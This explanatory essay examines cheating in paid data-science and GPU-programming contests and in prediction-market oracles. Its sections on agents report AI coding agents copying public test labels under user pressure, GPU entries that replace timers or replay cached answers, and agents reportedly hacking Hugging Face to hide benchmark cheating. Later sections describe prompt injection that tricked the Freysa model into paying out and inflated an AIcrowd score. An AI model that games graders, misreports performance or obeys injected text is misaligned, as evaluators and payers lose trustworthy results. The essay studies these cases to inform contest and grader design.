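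In May 2026, five days before the end of a $10,000 Zindi contest on predicting solar radiation, a participant listed eight accounts in a forum thread titled *How to catch a cheater?* (2026). The participant claimed that one person had created all eight that day, used all ten submissions allowed on each and reached similar, very good scores. If so, that person had 80 extra submissions scored against the public labels.

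The participant doubted that a code review would catch this. Someone who knows roughly what the labels are can choose weights for combining ordinary models so that the combined predictions are close to those labels. The labels themselves don't need to appear in the code, and the weights look like the result of normal tuning.

Zindi removed the listed users and several others from the leaderboard and put them on probation. One person on the list objected that their account was older and had not submitted anything for five days, and another user apologized to them. Another participant complained that Zindi had removed the secondary accounts but left the cheaters' main ones. Several people wanted identity checks, which Kaggle uses, though one warned of the cost and the legal burden. Another suggestion was to stop people from joining in the last week or two. The solar contest had accepted new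 entrants until its final day. A Zindi contest that opened the next month closed enrolment nine days before the deadline, though this may not have been a response to the dispute.

### When the answers are in the data

The Ladder and submission limits don't help if contestants can get the labels without using the leaderboard. From December 2018 to March 2019, PetFinder.my, a Malaysian pet adoption site, offered RM 100,000 in prizes in a Kaggle contest to predict how quickly pets would find homes. It wanted to use the winning models to help shelters write better profiles for their animals.

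Vice's *Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal* quotes PetFinder.my's founder, Andy Koh, on how the winning team, BestPetting, cheated. The team obtained the hidden answers, probably by collecting data from Kaggle or PetFinder.my, and disguised them in its code. The code used a real answer for only one pet in ten, and Koh wrote that this kept the team's score "realistic". It looked up the answers through many layers of functions with dull names such as "process".

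The discovery came nine months after the contest. Benjamin Minixhofer, a teenager who had finished sixth, was helping PetFinder.my put the winning models to use and found the hidden answers. Minixhofer calculated that the team would otherwise have scored about 0.43 and come about 100th, instead of winning $10,000. (Vice gives the winning score as 0.912 out of 1, which is hard to reconcile with this account, because correcting one guess in ten would normally raise a score of 0.43 only to about 0.5.)

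Kaggle banned one member of the team, who promised to return the money and wrote that the motive was "never about the money but rather about the Kaggle points". A solver can therefore gain more from cheating than the prize's cash value.

Rerunning BestPetting's code on the contest data would have reproduced its score, because the program contained the answers. Minixhofer thought hosts should make winners publish their code so that more people could read it. Testing the code on pets listed after the entry deadline would have been a stronger check, because nobody could have collected those answers in advance.

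In June 2026 a Zindi contest apparently leaked its answers by accident. The contest, held on behalf of two United Nations agencies, offered 1,000 Swiss francs for identifying fish-farming ponds. A day after it opened, BigZ (2026) pointed out in *Critical Data Leakage* that the training file listed all 570 examples labelled 0, followed by all 393 labelled 1. The test file seemed to follow the same order, which would let a contestant get a perfect score by ranking the examples by row number. Someone on the leaderboard already had a perfect score.

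BigZ had indirect evidence for this. The measurements that went with a label of 1 in the training file also rose with row number in the test file, and the two patterns had a correlation of 0.911. Another participant reproduced the finding and asked Zindi to shuffle the rows and rescore everyone. None of the first six replies came from Zindi.

Splitting the test set into public and private parts gives no protection here, because the row order would leak information about the answers in both parts. A reviewer could easily spot code that ranks rows by number. But a contestant might also exploit the leak unknowingly, by leaving the row number among the inputs to an otherwise ordinary model.

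### Agents that win honestly

In March 2026, a data scientist guiding three language models won a Kaggle playground competition on predicting which customers would leave a telephone company. NVIDIA's *Winning a Kaggle Competition with Generative AI–Assisted Coding* reports that the language models wrote more than 600,000 lines of code and ran 850 experiments. The winning entry combined 150 of the resulting predictive models in four layers.

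The agents mostly judged their experiments by cross-validation, which means training on part of the labelled data and testing on the rest, then rotating the parts. This meant they didn't have to use a leaderboard submission to test each idea. At the cancer contest's limit of five a day, 850 submissions would have taken almost six months. Much of this work was what Qiu and colleagues call mechanical effort, but the person still chose the general approach and contributed ideas. Another contestant came third in a Kaggle contest after leaving the coding to an agent for 11 weeks, according to darragh's *i stopped coding for 11 weeks and still placed 3rd on kaggle*.

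Agents working without an expert have done less well, at least with the models of early 2026. For *AI Agents in Data Science Competitions*, Clark gave Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex 24 hours each on past contests from the platform DrivenData. In two practice contests, they finished ahead of 87–96% of the field. In a prize contest on scoring recordings of young children, Claude came 33rd of 37, below the organisers' own sample solution. An earlier version of its solution would have come 19th, but Claude had chosen one that fitted the training data better. In another contest, it planned five rounds of cross-validation and did only one.

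Some mistakes of this kind look like cheating. In *How AI agents helped me win a Kaggle silver medal*, Lukyanenko describes finishing 93rd of more than 6,000 teams in an oil-well contest with code written almost entirely by agents. Claude kept trying to type in the answers for the three visible test wells, which would have been useless because Kaggle replaces those wells with hidden ones for scoring.

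Rules on agents vary between contests. ML Marathon's *Code of Conduct & Rules*, which covers a series of 2026 contests run on Kaggle by the University of Wisconsin, describes coding agents as "allowed and expected", though individual contests may permit only certain models. HeroX and The Learning Agency have published contest rules that allow automated machine-learning tools if the contestant has the right licence, while Zindi bans such tools. In a 2026 contest with sensitive data, DrivenData banned Codex, ChatGPT and other tools that retain what users upload, but allowed models that run on a contestant's own computer. CAR-bench, a contest for AI agents, targets cheating rather than the tool by allowing lookup tables unless they contain test answers.

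### What agents do when the answers are within reach

*Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents take shortcuts when a user keeps asking for a higher score. Its benchmark, AgentPressureBench, has 34 tasks based on Kaggle contests, of which 10 use tables, 12 use text and 12 use images. Each task has training data, a public test set and a private test set. The agent can't see the private set, but the labels for the public set are in its working folder.

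The agent starts with a weak program and edits it over up to 30 rounds. At the end of each round, the benchmark trains and scores the program, and a simulated user reports the public score and demands a better one. Chen and colleagues ran 13 agents three times on each task, for 1,326 runs in all. They counted a run as exploitative if the agent used the public labels as a shortcut in at least one round.

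This happened in 403 runs, about 30%, and at least once in every task. Only one agent, Llama 3.3 70B, never did it. In roughly half of the exploitative rounds, agents copied the labels straight into their answers, and in almost half they trained on them, with some doing both. GPT-5.4, which was also a contestant, judged the runs. People who checked a sample agreed with its judgments 92% of the time, and most of its errors were missed exploits, so the true total may be higher.

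More capable agents exploited the public labels more often. Chen and colleagues ranked the agents by their best results on the private data and by how often they exploited the labels. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.77 after five rounds and 0.72 after 30, where 1 would mean the two orders matched exactly. GPT-5.4 exploited the labels in 97% of its runs. It often reached a perfect public score early and then stopped, which left it little time to improve on the private data. With only 13 agents from four model families, the correlation may partly reflect how particular companies train their models. The GPT models exploited the labels in 61% of runs and the Claude models in 27%.

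The user's tone made a difference. Chen and colleagues tried four tones on three tasks with four of the agents, which gave 12 runs per tone.

| User's tone | Runs with an exploit by round 5 | Average round of first exploit | Private performance (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 3 of 12 | 19.67 | 0.92 |
| Firm | 7 of 12 | 8.17 | 0.44 |
| Insistent | 9 of 12 | 4.08 | 0.33 |
| Abusive | 5 of 12 | 12.17 | 0.31 |

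Abuse led to fewer early exploits than insistence did, but there were so few runs that the difference could be chance. The last column, which is more useful to a payer, shows that the friendly user got by far the best results on the private data.

The prompt's wording mattered even more. With the usual insistent prompt, all 12 runs were exploitative. When the prompt added that the public labels were for evaluation, not for training or tuning, nine were. In one of these, Claude Opus 4.6 decided that it shouldn't train on the labels, but then copied them into its answers. When the prompt explicitly forbade using the labels for training, tuning or prediction, only one run was exploitative.

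So at least some of the behaviour came from unclear instructions. Data scientists often train a final model on all the labels they have, and the usual prompt didn't forbid it. Copying the answers is harder to excuse, because it doesn't help a model work on new cases.

On a task of reading old Japanese handwriting, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1.00 on the public data by copying labels left in its folder, and 0.00 on the private data. That entry would have earned the full payout if the prize had depended on the public score, but the copied answers would have earned no credit on a private leaderboard. No prize money was at stake, and a real contest would not leave the labels in the contestant's folder.

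Contestants who want to stay within the rules should put an explicit ban in their prompts, since doing so takes little effort. The organiser can't rely on such bans, because each contestant writes their own agent's instructions.

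## What happened when AI agents entered contests that grade by running code?

A contest for fast programs has to run each entry to see whether it works and how long it takes, and a running program can interfere with the test. Most prediction contests avoid this risk because the entry is a file of guesses, which can't do anything while it is being scored. AI agents have won contests for fast programs by writing good code, but one reached the top of a leaderboard by getting around the timer.

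### What an entry shares with its grader

Most of the recent cases involve code for GPUs, the graphics processors that companies use to train and run AI models. Programmers call a small GPU program a "kernel", which is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant. A typical grader generates inputs, runs both a trusted program and the entry on them, and compares the answers. If the answers are close enough, the grader runs the entry again and times it.

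The trusted program's answer may stay in the GPU's memory after the program finishes. An entry that requests memory can then receive that same space, and if it writes nothing there, it may return the right answer. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists this among the common cheats on its benchmark. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes a simple fix, which is to keep the trusted answer in place until the comparison is over so that the entry can't receive that memory.

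An entry can also manipulate the timing. GPUs take their work from queues, so a timer that measures only one queue misses any work the entry puts in another. An entry that runs in the same process as the timer may be able to replace it. An entry can also store data between calls, including answers it computed before the timing began.

*SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark for GPU code, rejected 589 of its agents' submissions (14.5%) for such tricks, most of which were of four kinds.

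| What the entry did | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated with less precise numbers than the task required | 259 | 6.4% |
| Replaced the timing functions | 134 | 3.3% |
| Put work where the clock didn't look | 100 | 2.5% |
| Saved answers during the correctness check and replayed them | 67 | 1.6% |

In the most common trick, the entry does the calculation less precisely than it should and relies on the checker's tolerance for error, without tampering with the grader. If these entries are excluded, the share of rejected submissions falls to about 8%.

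Isolating the grader from the code it grades prevents some of this. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) runs its timer and accuracy test in separate processes that the entry can't alter. *BenchShield* (2026) argues that protecting the scorer isn't enough, because an agent can affect its score at any point in the interaction before scoring.

### GPU MODE and its prizes

GPU MODE is a community of GPU programmers that runs contests on its own platform, KernelBot. The platform runs contestants' code on real hardware and ranks it by speed. *KernelBot*, the paper that introduced the platform, reports that the platform received more than 25,000 submissions in its first two contests after opening in March 2025, and that it publishes every entry when a contest ends. The grading code is also public, so a solver can study the checker before writing anything.

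AMD's *New GPU MODE Virtual Hackathon* (2026) announced a contest with $1.1 million in prizes for speeding up language models on AMD's chips. GPU MODE ran the qualifying round, which had three problems, from 6 March to 6 April 2026. The top ten entrants each won $10,000 and then competed for the remaining $1 million. A team that fell from tenth place to eleventh therefore lost $10,000 and its chance at a grand prize of $350,000 or $650,000.

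These contests suit agents well. In *Auto-research with codex*, sankalp explains that an agent can use GPU MODE's command-line tool to test, time and submit entries by itself. Although new to the problem's mathematics, sankalp made more than 1,500 submissions in two weeks and came 12th of 183. That is over 100 a day, whereas Kaggle allowed five a day in its cancer-scan contest.

Agents can also win without tricks. SyFI (2026), a group at the University of Washington, entered a GPU contest at the MLSys conference that had a separate mode for agents working alone. Its agent took first place in one track without any human-written GPU code.

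### The eigenvalue entry that returned old answers

In July 2026 the top entry in GPU MODE's eigenvalue contest showed a time of 1.203 milliseconds, compared with 7.1 milliseconds for second place. Twinkle, the agent behind the top entry, later explained in *The 1.2 ms Eigensolver That Never Ran* that the entry had stored its answers before the timer started.

The task was to take a symmetric matrix A, a square grid of numbers that mirrors itself across the diagonal, and find a matrix Q and a list of numbers L, the eigenvalues, for which

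AQ = Q diag(L) and QᵀQ = I.

diag(L) is a matrix with the eigenvalues on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves any matrix it multiplies unchanged. The checker tested whether both equations held and whether A could be rebuilt from Q and L. The contest had 13 workloads, ranging from 20 small matrices to hundreds of larger ones, and the score was the geometric mean of the 13 running times.

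Twinkle had spent days on honest methods. It looked for structure in each matrix that allowed a shortcut, and otherwise called NVIDIA's own solver. The best version that passed every test took 29.932 milliseconds. Progress was slow partly because the score was a geometric mean, so even halving the time for one workload improved it by only about 5%. One elaborate method saved several milliseconds on a workload that took about 120, but improved the overall score by less than 1%.

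However, the grader generated its inputs only once. It ran the entry on copies of them to check the answers, then timed the entry on the same numbers. Twinkle's entry solved each problem during the untimed check and saved the answers. During the timed run, it recognised the inputs and returned the saved answers. Recognising the inputs took most of the 1.203 milliseconds.

The grader cleared one of the GPU's short-term memories between runs, but the answers were stored elsewhere. It also rechecked the answers after the timed run, and every check passed because the answers were correct. The checks couldn't show when the solver had obtained the answers, just as a correct answer in the Q-Day Prize couldn't show how the solver had obtained it.

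The entry would have been unsafe in ordinary use. It identified a batch of matrices by its dimensions and 256 sampled numbers, although the batch could hold about 168 million. If two batches with the same dimensions matched at those 256 points, the entry would have returned the answers for the wrong batch, but the contest never tested this case.

Saving answers can be legitimate. A service that repeatedly receives the same matrix should save its answer, and 1.203 milliseconds would be a fair figure for a repeat request. But the contest was meant to measure how fast a program could solve a new problem, so Twinkle's account treats the score as an exploit and claims no advance in the mathematics.

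It proposes that every timed call use an input the entry has never seen before. Keeping the inputs secret isn't enough if they repeat, because the entry can save its answer the first time and reuse it in later calls. Organisers can also start a new process for each measurement, which is slower but wipes the entry's ordinary memory. Banning suspicious code is a weaker defence, since a program can hide saved answers in files, shared memory or the GPU.

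By 13 July the entry was gone from the leaderboard. Its owner's remaining entry ranked 27th and took about 40 milliseconds, while the leader's took 6.6. The account mentions no cash prize.

### Fifteen calls at once

In an earlier contest, sponsored by NVIDIA, an agent's entry got a misleading time even though it did all its work while being timed. GPU MODE analyzed the entry in March 2026. The problem was to multiply several groups of matrices, and NVIDIA's *Blackwell NVFP4 Hackathon Terms and Conditions* set the entry period as 17 January to 13 February.

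The grader timed 15 calls together and divided the total by 15. This is a common way to measure very short tasks, and it is accurate if each call does its own work. The agent's entry combined the work of all 15 calls into a single GPU run.

Starting a GPU program takes time, even when it has little to do. In GPU MODE's tests, this program took about 19.6 microseconds to process one small block of work and 19.7 microseconds to process 16. The combined run started the program once instead of 15 times. GPU MODE reran the entry's method on the contest's test cases, and in three of them the average was well below the true time for one call.

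| Test case | One call by itself | 15 calls combined | Average reported | Apparent speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39.23 μs | 345.98 μs | 23.07 μs | 1.70 times |
| 3 | 21.34 μs | 126.98 μs | 8.47 μs | 2.52 times |
| 4 | 18.75 μs | 72.51 μs | 4.83 μs | 3.88 times |

A user with 15 problems to solve together would have saved that time, but a single problem would have taken 18.75 microseconds in the last case, almost four times the reported figure.

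The entry turned the trick off for the remaining test case, where each call did more work and the start-up overhead mattered less. When GPU MODE forced it on, the gain was only 8%. The agent had evidently tailored the trick to the cases where it helped most.

A grader can prevent this by giving the entry one input, then stopping the clock and checking the answer before it gives the next, so that the entry has no later calls to combine.

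### Winning entries that fail on new inputs

An entry can also win without falsifying its run time and still be of little use to the payer. GPU MODE held four contests for matrix calculations in the summer of 2026, including the eigenvalue contest. For *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026), Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues tested the top five entries in each contest on inputs that the contests hadn't used.

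Fountoulakis and colleagues' main case is the second of two contests on QR factorisation, which splits a matrix into two simpler ones. The winning entry was 107 times as fast as the baseline, a standard routine from NVIDIA. All five leading entries had passed every accuracy test. The researchers then used the organisers' own generator to make 1,050 new test cases and the organisers' checker to judge the answers.

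| Final rank | New cases failed, out of 1,050 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 155 |
| 2 | 46 |
| 3 | 327 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 357 |
| NVIDIA baseline | 0 |

On some matrices, the winning entry returned non-finite values. Four of the five entries contained special code for kinds of matrix the generator was known to produce. One of them checked four matrices in a batch and, if they matched a known pattern, processed only 768 of the 1,024 columns.

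Taking advantage of structure is good engineering when the program first confirms that the structure is there, and Twinkle's honest solver did something similar. A program that looks at a few matrices and assumes the rest are alike is using structure to pass the test. Fountoulakis and colleagues don't establish that anyone meant to cheat, but a payer who wanted reliable software would have had the same problem either way.

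More tests would have caught most of these entries quickly. The winner failed about 15% of the cases, so 20 new random ones would have exposed it with a probability of about 96%. The fourth-placed entry failed only three in 1,050, so exposing it with 95% probability would take more than 1,000 cases. Random testing takes many cases when failures are rare, and a solver who knows the test generator can make failures rare on the inputs it produces.

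The checker also had weaknesses. To test it, the researchers rounded the inputs to much lower precision before passing them to NVIDIA's routine. The checker rejected most of the results for small matrices but only 49 of 450 for the three largest sizes, because its tolerance grows with matrix size. In the eigenvalue contest, NVIDIA's solver failed the checker on 38 inputs, so a rule that disqualified an entry for a single failure could have excluded the industry's standard tool.

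### KernelGuard

GPU MODE's organisers received so many submissions that they built a program to look for cheating. Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, in *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*. The program has three layers.

The layer that needs the fewest resources is a set of rules, first written by experts, that searches an entry's code for known tricks. Another layer compares the reported time with a physical minimum. For example, if a task requires reading 8 gigabytes from memory and the chip can read at most 8 terabytes a second, no honest entry can finish in under a millisecond. These limits have to be set conservatively, so they miss many cheating entries. The same chip could write out all the answers for one of the eigenvalue contest's large workloads in less than a tenth of a millisecond, so a limit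 based only on memory traffic would probably have missed the 1.203-millisecond entry.

KernelGuard's most compute-intensive layer is a language model that uses software tools to investigate an entry. When the model identifies a new trick with high confidence, the finding becomes another rule that takes little compute to run, so KernelGuard doesn't have to repeat the investigation.

Baslak and colleagues report results from three AMD contests over 32 days. Before KernelGuard was in place, 4,889 of 141,800 submissions (3.45%) were hacked, compared with 152 of 40,998 (0.37%) afterwards. The length of the period and the number of problems match the qualifying round of the $1.1 million contest. Submissions averaged 5,700 a day, too many for people to read them all.

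### Did cheating really fall by nine-tenths?

It may have, but the two percentages can't settle it. Suppose a share h of submissions are hacks, the detector catches a share s of those, and it wrongly flags a share f of the honest ones. Then the share it flags is

hs + (1 − h)f.

This figure could drop because solvers stopped cheating, which would lower h, or because they learned to avoid detection, which would lower s. If hacks had stayed at 3.45% and the detector had gone from catching all of them to catching one in nine, the flagged share would have fallen by about as much as it did.

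Anyone can install a version of the detector and run it on their own code, according to its documentation, *KernelGuard*. An agent could therefore revise a trick until the rules no longer flagged it, though the trick might still be caught by rules the organisers had added since or by the language model's review.

Other things also changed over the month, and no similar contest ran without the detector for comparison. The percentages count submissions rather than people, and an agent may submit the same trick hundreds of times, so much of the drop could have come from a few frequent cheaters leaving. The later period was also closer to the deadline. Several of the people who built KernelGuard had also built KernelBot.

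KernelBot has published code from the $1.1 million contest, so other researchers could run a different detector on entries from both periods and have people read a random sample of the unflagged entries. The published files leave out duplicates, so this wouldn't reproduce the exact percentages, but it would show whether many hacks went undetected.

*InferenceBench* (2026), a test of how well agents can speed up language models, included a small check of this kind. Its researchers labelled 50 runs by hand and compared their labels with their AI detector's. The detector had missed one violation and flagged no honest runs. But the sample was small, and even a detector that wrongly flagged 6% of honest runs would have about a 5% chance of flagging none in a sample of 50 honest runs.

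### Honest entries that look like cheating

In *When the AI Safety Net Catches the Wrong Fish*, Johnson describes being wrongly flagged for cheating. The research group METR had set a public challenge to write a fast GPU program, with an automatic check for cheating. Johnson, working with Claude, changed an ordinary setting that can reduce the time a GPU spends waiting for memory. The program gave the right answers, and the AI reviewer classed it as legitimate, but the system flagged it as reward hacking and kept it off the leaderboard.

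The accused entry was slightly slower than Johnson's earlier version, processing about 423,000 numbers a second. Johnson reported the fault to METR. This is a single case from a personal blog and concerns a different detector from KernelGuard, so it doesn't show how often such mistakes happen.

When cheating is rare, most of a detector's accusations can be wrong even if its error rate is low. Suppose a detector catches 90% of hacks and wrongly flags 1% of honest entries (invented figures). If 3.45% of 100,000 entries are hacks, it flags about 3,100 hacks and 970 honest entries, so about one accusation in four is wrong. If only 0.37% are hacks, it flags about 330 hacks and 1,000 honest entries, so about three accusations in four are wrong. An organiser should therefore trust a detector's accusations less as it deters more cheating, because a larger share of them will be wrong.

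KernelGuard's documentation describes a default setting and a stricter one that catches more. A contest with a $10,000 prize for tenth place might use the strict setting to choose which entries people read, but that setting would be a poor basis for automatic disqualification.

Another approach, used in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), is to have one language model judge each successful run and a second try to overturn the verdict. The second model looks for a violation if the first accepted the run, and tests whether the evidence holds up if the first rejected it. A third model decides when they disagree. The final verdicts matched the human consensus in all 31 cases where there was one, which is encouraging, though the sample is again small.

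### Cheating without a prize

Agents take similar shortcuts in benchmarks, which offer no prize money but which AI developers use to compare their models. In its own tests, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that agents had solved some of the security puzzles in a benchmark called Cybench by looking up the answers or a walkthrough online. In SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix old bugs in real software, some looked at newer versions of the software that already contained the fix. The agents could find these answers because CAISI had given them internet access so that they could install the programs they needed.

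In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a security benchmark broke into the AI platform Hugging Face to try to hide their cheating, according to iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating*.

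## Can a vote, a panel or a language model decide who gets paid?

No program can test whether two governments have made peace, which project most deserves a grant, or how dangerous a reported bug is. Payers have left such questions to token holders who vote, language models and expert reviewers. A rich token holder can swing a vote, a clever message can sway a model, and experts are harder to fool but run out of time.

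### How an optimistic oracle settles a bet

On Polymarket, a prediction market, people trade shares in the answers to questions about future events. Each share pays $1 if its answer is right and nothing otherwise. Since 2022 Polymarket has relied on UMA, an "optimistic" oracle, meaning it accepts an answer unless somebody objects.

When a Polymarket market is ready to settle, a proposer submits an answer and posts a bond, a deposit they lose if the answer is wrong. If nobody objects within a few hours, the answer stands and the winners collect. Anyone can dispute the answer by posting a bond too. The first dispute restarts the process with a new proposal, and a second sends the question to holders of UMA's cryptocurrency. They vote for two to four days, with one vote per token, according to *Polymarket’s Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes* (Devor, 2026).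 Polymarket told Devor that only 0.21% of its markets had needed a vote in the past year.

Votes stay hidden until the end, and voters in the minority lose part of their stake to the majority. Critics told DL News that this discourages people from voting for what they believe. Suppose a voter gains g by siding with the majority, loses l by opposing it, and thinks the majority will choose Yes with probability q. A Yes vote is worth

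qg − (1 − q)l

on average, and a No vote is worth (1 − q)g − ql. Yes is the better choice whenever q is above one half, whatever actually happened. If voters expect one another to be truthful, the truth wins. If they expect a big holder to prevail, following that holder pays better.

### The Ukraine minerals vote

Traders put about $7 million into a market on whether Donald Trump would secure a minerals agreement with Ukraine by the end of March 2025. The market settled as "Yes" on 25 March, although nobody had confirmed a deal, according to CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces backlash over resolving disputed $7 million Trump-Ukraine market*. One holder reportedly cast 5 million tokens, 25% of the votes, through three accounts. ForkLog attributes that claim to the journalist Colin Wu, who cited a statement from the team on the chat platform Discord.

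Polymarket admitted that the market had "resolved against the expectations of our users" but refused refunds, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*. The reports call this an attack, but the large holder had only a quarter of the votes, which isn't enough to win alone. Other voters must have agreed with the holder, followed the holder to avoid the penalty, or misread the question, and the vote totals don't show which.

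UMA's main change came that August and applied to proposers rather than voters. In *UMIP-189*, Poettcker (2025) proposed a version of the oracle that lets Polymarket accept proposed answers only from addresses with a good record, while anyone may still dispute them. According to UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025), wrong proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68% in the first month. The approved list grew from 37 addresses to 177 by November.

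One critic quoted by Polymarket Guide objected that the problem was verifying proposals, not making them. An employee of Risk Labs, which develops UMA, replied that the approved addresses already made 96% of proposals. If that figure is right, and excluding the other 4% caused the whole drop in wrong answers, the excluded proposers had been wrong more than 30 times as often as the approved ones. Excluding them would be a real gain in efficiency, but the disputed Ukraine result came from a vote, and the voting process did not change.

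The drop in disputes was also temporary. Token holders settled 230 Polymarket contracts in April 2026, up from 79 six months earlier, according to Outlook Money.

### Three disputes in 2026

Two weeks into the Iran war, reporters asked Trump whether he had spoken to Xi Jinping about it, and he said he had. In a $12 million market, traders were betting on whether the two would talk in March, but Chinese state media never confirmed a conversation. Devor reports that a voter with roughly 10% of the vote announced a "Yes" on Discord, and the odds of "Yes" climbed as high as 96.5% although there was no fresh news. Polymarket then declared that there was no consensus of credible reporting. Dozens of voters switched, and the market settled as "No". Hiding the ballots did little good because voters could announce their votes, and Polymarket's statement led everyone to expect a "No" majority instead.

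The next case arose from a gap in the specification. In a Polymarket market with more than $60 million in trading volume, traders bet on whether Strategy, a company that holds bitcoin, would sell any by 31 May. On 1 June, Strategy disclosed that it had sold 32 bitcoins between 26 and 31 May. Polymarket told voters that confirmation after the deadline didn't count, according to The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale Puts UMA's Token-Voting Oracle* (2026). Traders who had bet on "Yes" answered that the question was about the date of the sale, not the date of the filing.

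In June the United States and Iran announced an interim agreement to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, and Polymarket bettors disputed whether it counted as a "permanent peace deal". The question went to a vote, and "Yes" won. More than 99% of the voting power had backed "Yes" while the vote was still open, according to The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal*. Losing bettors told CTech that nobody had signed anything before the 15 June deadline and the parties had spoken only of 60 days to negotiate a final ceasefire. Some have threatened to sue, according to Ynet's *Bettors threaten lawsuit over Polymarket’s Iran deal ruling*. Near-unanimity is weak evidence that the voters were right, since the penalty pushes them towards whichever side looks likely to win.

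### Who votes

In *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, Dina (2026) reports that nine holders control half the voting power. According to DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market*, Bloomberg found that nine wallets had "essentially always voted together and for the winning position". Their winning record proves little, because a bloc with half the votes rarely loses. They may have voted together because they colluded or because they read the rules the same way.

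Some voters also bet on the disputes they decide. Devor checked a random sample of 50 disputes and found that 36 included voters with money on the outcome, all of whom voted the way they had bet. This doesn't prove that the bets influenced the votes, since someone who thinks the answer is "Yes" would bet and vote that way. UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, said the conflicted votes had not changed any result. Chepkova's *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (2026) reports that a Wall Street Journal analysis found conflicted voters in far fewer disputes, about one in five.

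A prominent voter known as Scout, whom a UMA community group removed over manipulation allegations, defended the practice to the Journal. Scout said the choice was between "traders with a conflict of interest, or morons with no conflict of interest". The argument has some merit, since people who follow an obscure question closely enough to judge it often do so because they have money on it.

### What it costs to buy a verdict

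A token vote is safe against a purely financial attacker only if controlling it costs more than the attacker can gain from the verdict. The attacker can sell the tokens afterwards, so the cost is the loss on resale, not the purchase price. If the attacker needs n tokens, buys them at an average price b and sells them at s, the condition for safety is

n(b − s) > G,

where G is the attacker's gain from all the verdicts that those tokens decide.

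Suppose honest voters hold 20 million tokens. An attacker buys slightly more than that at an average of $1 each and later sells them for 40 cents each, losing about $12 million. The vote is safe as long as nobody can gain $12 million by corrupting it. But if the same tokens can vote on five disputes at once, a gain of $2.4 million from each is enough to cover the loss.

Polymarket told Devor that penalties for wrong votes protect the system. They deter a minority from lying, but an attacker with a majority pays no penalty and collects from the honest voters. An attacker who already owns enough tokens for a majority risks only a fall in their value.

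In May 2026 all UMA tokens together were worth about $46 million, and their price was 98% below its 2021 peak. The contracts that went to a vote in April had more than $1 billion in trading volume. Volume counts a share each time it changes hands, so the amount that depended on the verdicts was much smaller. But the tokens have lost value while the markets they protect have grown, which weakens that protection whether or not anyone has exploited this yet.

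Other exchanges avoid token votes. Kalshi, a US rival, rules on its own markets, and Polymarket's separate US platform doesn't use UMA either. On Hyperliquid, the computers that run the blockchain read a data source named in advance. This method works only for questions that such a source can answer. UMA has also moved towards named operators. In July, OpenZeppelin (2026) audited contracts that connect UMA to a new version of Polymarket. Under these contracts, a trusted resolver must approve the final result, and Polymarket's administrator or arbitrator has a separate way to settle a market. These operators can stop a corrupt vote, but traders then have to trust them, which the vote was meant to avoid.

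### Talking a model into paying

A language model can read a messy question in seconds and has no bets of its own. Freysa, a game launched on 22 November 2024, tested whether one could be trusted with money. The model controlled a pool of cryptocurrency and had instructions never to release it. Anyone could pay to send it a message, and whoever persuaded it to transfer the pool would keep the money. The fee rose with each attempt, and 70% of it went into the pool, according to Bitcoinist.

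The Freysa game ended when a player persuaded a language model to pay out about $47,000. The winner convinced the model that its function for paying out money was for accepting contributions, then offered to contribute. By then, 195 people had sent 482 messages, the last of which cost up to $444.36. Willison (2024), in *0xfreysa/agent*, calls the game a prompt-injection challenge with a financial incentive, where prompt injection means supplying text that a model mistakes for instructions. OECD's *AI Bot Freysa Manipulated to Transfer $47K Prize Pool* (2024) lists the payout as an AI incident that harmed property, although the aim of the game was to fool the model.

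The model had refused 481 times, but that record was useless when a single failure could lose everything. If each message has a 1 in 500 chance of succeeding, there is about a 62% chance that at least one of 482 messages will succeed. The fee didn't deter enough people, because even at $444 an attempt was worth making for anyone who thought it had more than about a 1% chance of success. Most of each fee was also added to the prize.

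The grader in a contest that AIcrowd ran with Meta had the same weakness. In *Is there any leaked in public leaderboard?*, a participant named tereka asked how an entry could have scored 100% and suspected leaked data. An organiser answered that prompt injection had caused the high scores. The organisers were discussing clearer rules and technical fixes with Meta, and promised to check all code before naming the winners.

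People noticed that trick because it produced a perfect score. An entrant who used it to gain only a few percentage points might have gone unnoticed, as BestPetting did for nine months in the pet-adoption contest. KernelGuard's model judge is exposed to the same kind of attack because it reads code that contestants wrote.

### Buterin's objection

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, argued in a 2024 essay that making a model part of a system's rules creates a dilemma. If the model is secret, outsiders can't verify how it decides, so they have to trust its operator. If it is public, an attacker can run a private copy, refine a deceptive input until it works, and then use that input on the real system. Anyone could inspect Freysa's prompt and source code.

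In September 2025, Buterin wrote that if an AI allocates funding, "people WILL put a jailbreak plus 'gimme all the money'" wherever they can. ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin warns against naive AI governance in crypto* describes his alternative, an open market in which many models compete and a human jury evaluates them. Several models are harder to fool than one, and their makers have a reason to expose one another's flaws. But if the models share a weakness, one deceptive text could fool them all.

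Sreeram Kannan, who founded the crypto project EigenLayer, worried that there may never be an objective answer to which public project most deserved money, so there may be nothing to grade the competing models against. Kannan also expected developers to solve jailbreaks fairly quickly. But making jailbreaks rare isn't enough to protect a payout if an attacker can easily try many times. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of working, the chance that at least one of a million attempts works is about 63%.

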